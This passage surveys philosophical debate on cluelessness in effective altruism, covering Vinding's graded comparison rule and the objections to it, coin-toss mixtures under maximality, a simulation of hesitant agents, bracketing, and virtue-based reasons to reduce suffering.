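D compares one action with doing nothing. Ranking actions by their D scores would give bad results, since a certain but tiny benefit scores 1, while an enormous possible benefit with a tiny possible harm scores slightly less. To compare two actions, Vinding suggests using the midpoint of each one's range of expected values. If neither action is better on every function, the one with the higher midpoint is better to a degree equal to the distance between the midpoints divided by half the combined width of the two ranges. He offers this as a simple illustration and expects that better graded rules exist.

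Clifton objected that the rule violates independence, the principle that adding the same thing to both options should not change which is better. Vinding replied with an example in which the set of probability functions has four extreme points.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | | |
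| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

A starts with the higher midpoint and is better to degree 0.5. The background represents consequences that will occur whichever option you choose. Adding it to both options makes B better to degree 0.5, even though the difference between A and B on each function does not change.

Vinding answers that this may not be a defect. The background is bad where A does best and good where B does worst, so it changes which functions set the ends of each range. The background is relevant if we should judge an option by the range of total value we might expect from it. He agrees that the background could never change which outcome is actually better. He also points out that reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and he considers maximality's results worse.

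The objection is more serious for an impartial altruist than this reply suggests. The background includes everything in the universe that the choice does not affect, such as the welfare of beings in distant galaxies. A donor comparing two charities could need a view about those beings before the rule could rank the charities correctly. Using the midpoint rule therefore means giving up one of the best reasons to keep uncertainty about outcomes apart from uncertainty about strategies, which was Greaves's observation that we need only the difference in value between two actions, not the value of each.

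In his comments as a judge, Clifton said he would instead try taking the midpoint of the differences. In the example, A minus B ranges from −1 to 1 with or without the background, so A and B tie in both cases. But this rule can produce cyclic rankings. Suppose three options have values of (1, 2, −3), (−2, 3, −1) and (0, 0, 0) on three functions. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a midpoint of 0.5.

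Aldred and Tremlett also report that Mogensen took the problems with maximality seriously but was unsure how to understand the alternative, since whether to prefer A to B seems to be a yes-or-no question. Another commenter asked what the size of a range could tell us, arguing that we can't call a probability function an outlier if it belongs to the set only because nothing makes it more or less plausible than the others. Vinding doubts that plausibility is so sharply divided. Since we can tell plausible functions from implausible ones, he would be surprised if we could make no finer distinctions.

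### Are the ends of the range too vague?

A graded rule cannot help if we cannot tell which end of the range is further from zero, and DiGiovanni suspects that we cannot. In the earlier example about thinking before acting, further thought scores 0.2 on Vinding's measure. If the action you would otherwise take were worth +9 on the first function instead of +5, the score would be about −0.14. Nobody can estimate such values for the far future closely enough to tell these cases apart, so the sign of the score may be as unclear as the original comparison. DiGiovanni adds that small improvements can then fail to settle a choice even without maximality, in which case Vinding's argument for betting also fails. Clifton shares the worry and calls the boundaries "hopelessly fuzzy".

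Vinding allows for vague ends and accepts that we may be unable to rank options when D is close to zero. He expects this to happen much less often than incomparability does under maximality. He also argues that unawareness favours capacity building, because much of the value of capacity building is being able to act on considerations that nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni replied that this ability does not help if off-target effects very plausibly dominate the result. Vinding called it a big leap to conclude that no comparison can be justified. DiGiovanni referred him to the general arguments in the series and said that the burden of proof for any particular comparison seemed quite high.

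The disagreement is over whether the off-target effects of capacity building lean in any direction. Vinding's formula cannot settle this because it takes the range as given. He believes the arguments for low-footprint capacity building are stronger than those against it, but admits that his point about unawareness needs further development.

Vinding also suggests an easier comparison, between the strategies that seem best and worst. The expected difference between them should be larger, while the vagueness need not grow with it. He prefers not to say what the worst strategy might be. Even if the comparison succeeds, it gives people a reason to avoid the worst strategy but doesn't help them choose between building a movement and promoting cooperation.

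## Acting under uncertainty, and what remains if cluelessness is granted

Vinding ends the 2022 essay by recommending a middle way between overconfidence and passivity. Overconfidence is risky because strategies that look promising could turn out to do harm, but it is also bad to be so uncertain that we hesitate to act on the strategies that seem best. He thinks we have good reasons to pursue strategies like his three, as long as we remember how uncertain we are about them.

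The warning against hesitation holds only if some available action is better than waiting. In the example from the earlier sections, acting is worth +3 on one admissible probability function and −2 on another. Hesitating is therefore worse than acting by 3 on the first function and better by 2 on the second, so it is indeterminate whether hesitating is worse.

None of this favours inaction, which also has distant consequences that nobody can foresee. DiGiovanni does not recommend inaction, because his conclusion applies to it as well. He and Vinding agree that it is not a safe default, but only Vinding thinks there are impartial reasons against it.

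### When a coin toss beats doing nothing

In the essay that won first prize in the 2026 competition on cluelessness, Elliott Thornley offers a way to show that hesitation can be a mistake even under maximality. Thornley considers actions that are not best on any admissible function. Clifton explains in the judges' comments, which Aldred and Tremlett published, that under standard assumptions some random choice among the other options will beat such an action on every function.

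Suppose one project is worth +3 on the first function and −2 on the second, a rival project is worth −2 and +3, and doing nothing is worth 0 on both. Neither project is better than doing nothing. But if you toss a coin to choose between them, the expected value is +0.5 on both functions, so tossing the coin is better than doing nothing.

This works only if the projects offset each other's risks. If both were worth −2 on the second function, no mixture of them would beat doing nothing. Clifton doubts that we can recognise which real actions are not best on any function. Thornley also suggests choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one function, but Clifton considers this very weak support, because the same action may look terrible on another.

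### A simulation of clueless agents

*The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) tries to measure how much agents lose by hesitating, using a simulation. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and its code. The Effective Altruism Forum user dan.pandori chose the line of criticism from several the model proposed, reproduced the results, and endorses the argument.

In the first simulation, an agent chooses 500 times between ten interventions and a safe option worth zero. The true values of the interventions come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about half of them do harm. Each time the agent tries an intervention, it receives a noisy measurement of how well the intervention worked. The results are averages over 300 runs.

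| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Draws a possible value for each intervention from its current beliefs and acts if the best draw is above zero | 661 |
| Imprecise, picks freely | Picks at random among the options that maximality permits | 670 |
| Imprecise, defaults to safety | Tries an intervention only if its lowest admissible estimate is above zero | 0 |
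| Random | Picks any intervention at random | Near 0 |

The small difference between the first two agents is noise. Both do well, since an agent that knew the best intervention from the start would average about 770.

Both imprecise agents start with the same beliefs, in which the estimates for each intervention range from −1.5 to +1.5. After 12 trials of an intervention, the starting estimate counts for a quarter of the updated one, so the width of the range falls from 3 to 0.75. The agent that picks freely gathers data from such trials, and by the end it has narrowed eleven permissible options to one. The agent that defaults to safety never tries anything, so its estimates never improve, and its rule guarantees a score of zero in every run.

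dan.pandori concludes from this that where there is feedback, incomparability itself does almost no harm, and the damage comes from treating inaction as the default. This supports Vinding's warning against passivity in ordinary projects, where people find out how they did.

The second simulation removes the feedback. The agent chooses once between two actions, one of which does exactly as much good as the other does harm, and never learns the result. Its best guess about which action does good is unrelated to the truth. Over 200,000 trials, acting on the best guess scored an average of 0.001, the same as tossing a coin and indistinguishable from zero. The essay accepts that the argument for cluelessness is correct in this setting. Because it has no feedback, this simulation also resembles Vinding's problem more closely than the first one does.

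The essay answers that altruists can still learn which considerations matter by getting involved in a problem. In a third model, an agent can stay in a familiar field that yields 1 per step or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability *p*, the new field turns out well and yields 2 per step. Otherwise the agent takes a single loss of 50 and returns to the familiar field. With 10 steps available, entering is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.84, but the threshold falls to 0.34 with 100 steps and 0.09 with 500. An agent whose admissible values of *p* run from 0.15 to 0.9 should therefore enter if it has 500 steps, because entering is better at every value in that range. A policy of exploring and then adapting can be better than staying away, even if we cannot rank the individual actions it involves.

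However, in the model the harm happens only once, while the benefit continues. If a bad start instead caused a loss of 1 at every step, as it might by locking in a worse future, entering would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 0.5, however many steps there were. An agent whose range for *p* was 0.15 to 0.9 could then not rank the two policies.

DiGiovanni raised a different problem in the comments, which is that nobody knows how many steps we have. Someone who is sure that *p* is 0.5 should enter if they have 500 steps and stay away if they have 10, so they cannot choose if both horizons are admissible. He also argued that the model requires discovering all the considerations that determine whether an action does good or harm, which is much harder than discovering some new ones.

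In reply, dan.pandori described the remaining disagreement as empirical. When another commenter on *The Learning Trap* asked what to do about the far future, where feedback may not be practical, dan.pandori suggested that making and checking short- and medium-term predictions would improve our long-term ones. This assumes that success at small scales carries over to much larger ones, and the same assumption is the weak point in Vinding's analogy with chess.

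### Following the view that still gives advice

In 2022 Vinding argued that we can identify some good strategies despite our uncertainty. He took a different approach in two 2025 essays, *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (26 June) and *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* (13 August). He remains sceptical of long-term cluelessness in both, but he grants it for the sake of argument and asks whether we would still have reason to reduce suffering.

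In the June essay, Vinding imagines someone who is certain that consequentialism is true but unsure which version is best. They give 95% credence to a version that counts all consequences and 5% to one that counts only the consequences we can realistically assess. If we are clueless, only the second version guides action, because it leaves out the consequences that make us clueless. Vinding argues that the person should follow this guidance, since the first version offers no conflicting guidance, and that they would have reason to do so even if their credence in the second version were far below 5%.

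Vinding gives several reasons for taking the limited version at least slightly seriously. If someone near you were in agony and you could easily help, helping would seem right even though you could not foresee the long-run results. If "ought" implies "can", and nobody can deliberately shape the far future, then nobody has a duty to shape it. Other thoughtful people also give special weight to effects they can foresee. Tomasik, for example, devotes at least 40% of his resources to reducing suffering in the short term.

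Two toy models illustrate how far into the future such a view might extend. In the first, the population grows steadily while an exponential discount reduces the weight of later years, and 99% of the value we can expect to influence lies within about 700 years. A discount rate of about 0.95% a year would give this result if the population grew in proportion to time. The second allows for expansion into space, with the population growing as the cube of time. With a discount rate of about 0.1% a year, nearly all of that value would lie within 10,000 years.

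These models limit how much distant consequences count, but they don't show that we can assess the consequences that remain. Someone in the 1320s would have had to estimate effects up to the present day. Vinding says the exact scope is an open problem and might differ between subjects.

DiGiovanni agrees that if one view permits two options and every other view you take seriously permits only the first, you should choose the first, however little weight those other views have. He doubts that real choices are this simple. His example is a choice between donating to the Humane Slaughter Association, which tries to make slaughter less painful, and spending the money on yourself. The donation may spare animals pain soon, but it might also raise the price of meat from larger animals. If people then ate less of it, farming would need less land, and more wild animals might live and suffer on the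 land no longer farmed.

Suppose the donation prevents suffering worth 10 now but causes suffering worth 0.5 a year from the tenth year onwards. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later harm counts for about 6, so donating is better, but at 2% the harm counts for about 20 and outweighs the benefit. Two views that both limit the scope of concern can therefore imply opposite choices. We could weight them against each other, but DiGiovanni expects any such weights to be arbitrary, which would make us clueless again.

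Vinding replied that his approach does not rely on discount rates, which he had used only as an illustration. DiGiovanni answered that any other limit has the same problem, because we need a reason to include one set of consequences rather than a larger or smaller one.

The tiebreaker also depends on how we combine moral views. Suppose the unlimited version values an action at anywhere from −100 to +100, and the limited version values it at +10. If we average them using Vinding's weights of 95% and 5%, the result runs from −94.5 to +95.5, which doesn't settle whether to act, even though the limited version favors acting. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, proposes a rule that avoids this. When two options are incomparable overall, we find the largest groups of moral views that can still rank them, and follow those groups if they agree. For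 example, an impartial consequentialist may be clueless about whether to kick a puppy, since the cruelty might provoke an onlooker into working harder to prevent human extinction. It is wrong on other moral views, so under this rule we should not do it. The rule gives Vinding's tiebreaker a more general basis, but it does not specify how to weight different limits on scope.

### Bracketing the effects we cannot weigh

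*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to consequences. In the top-down version of the theory, we base a choice on the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom we can still tell which option is better in total. In Mogensen's choice between charities, we can tell that bednets do more good than a granted wish if we count only the children whom each donation directly helps. Counting everyone else as well makes us clueless, so we leave the others out and choose the bednets. In the bottom-up version, we set aside each beneficiary for whom we cannot tell which option is better, then add up the effects on the rest.

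Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours near-term work over attempts to shape the far future. The main objection is that bracketing can rank three options in a circle. It may also give no answer if the largest groups have conflicting interests, as when eating less meat helps farmed animals but increases suffering among wild ones. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), an essay that shared second place with Vinding's, defends the person-by-person version. DiGiovanni praised the essay but doubts that the best-justified forms of bracketing will guide action, because a donation for bednets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

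In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) also finds the problem more manageable for near-term help and argues that serious attempts to improve the long-term future are prone to backfire. If that is right, it weakens the case for Vinding's 2022 strategies, which he recommended partly for their value on long timescales.

### Virtue and local help

In the August essay, Vinding argues that people could have reason to reduce suffering even if no form of consequentialism gave any guidance. A compassionate person would not be indifferent to suffering. He thinks it would be more compassionate and principled to stop a slaughterhouse from boiling 1,000 chickens alive than to save 10 from the same fate, even if you had no idea which choice would reduce total suffering. For the same reason, it may be more virtuous to donate to a charity with a strong record of preventing suffering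 than to one picked at random.

Vinding's most forceful example is a general whose soldiers are torturing people on a large scale. The general could stop them at once, but the moral views he favours give no guidance because he is uncertain about the long-term results. By any ordinary idea of virtue, he should end the torture. Vinding treats virtue as a safety net for cases like this. He adds that cluelessness may even strengthen the case for moral excellence by removing the consequentialist objections to pursuing it.

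The chicken example shows that this approach still has to count some consequences, since 1,000 is better than 10 only because more animals escape. It therefore needs an account of which consequences a compassionate person should count. If the virtue is *impartial* compassion, distant beings matter too, and the original problem returns.

Vinding had made a similar point in his comments on DiGiovanni's series. He wrote that if we walked past a stranger in torment who urgently needed help, we would be right to help even if we could not say that doing so improves the world overall. He thought the same attitude should extend to many other ways of benefiting strangers.

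In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) says he is sympathetic but warns against extending the intuition far beyond everyday cases, especially to long-term work. Most people in effective altruism chose their projects because they expected them to do good on balance. He finds it suspiciously convenient to discover another reason for the same projects if that one fails.

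He thinks the intuition survives reflection only if three conditions hold. The people or animals you are trying to help must form a natural group, not one contrived to make the project look good. You must be justified in expecting to do good overall within that group. You must also have reason to expect that the project won't have large side effects, which could be good or bad, on other groups whose welfare is about as foreseeable.

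To DiGiovanni, research into humane slaughter for invertebrates seems to pass, because it has no obvious large risks for other animals in the near term. Vegan advocacy does less well because of its effects on wild animals. One commenter objected that those effects are much more speculative than the suffering in factory farms. DiGiovanni replied that lower demand for animal products would, at the margin, reduce farmland, a mechanism he considers fairly simple and well supported. He does not have the intuition at all for efforts to prevent the suffering of future digital minds, since every intervention he knows of could easily misfire.

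Vinding replied that he had brought up strangers because DiGiovanni's list of values that survive cluelessness mentioned care for those we love but not for strangers. DiGiovanni answered that a relationship gives you a reason to favour a friend, but helping a stranger before someone else because they are nearby seems arbitrary. He argued that if we help because suffering is terrible wherever it occurs, we cannot simply attend to the suffering we happen to notice. He called the situation unsettling and said he was confused about how far he endorses the intuition.

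Even if Vinding is right about strangers and chickens, his 2022 strategies are harder to defend this way. Someone who builds a movement to deal with whatever causes the most suffering a century from now cannot yet say whom it will help, and its side effects on others may be just as large as the benefits. A group rescuing chickens from a particular slaughterhouse can at least say which animals it expects to help and check whether it did.
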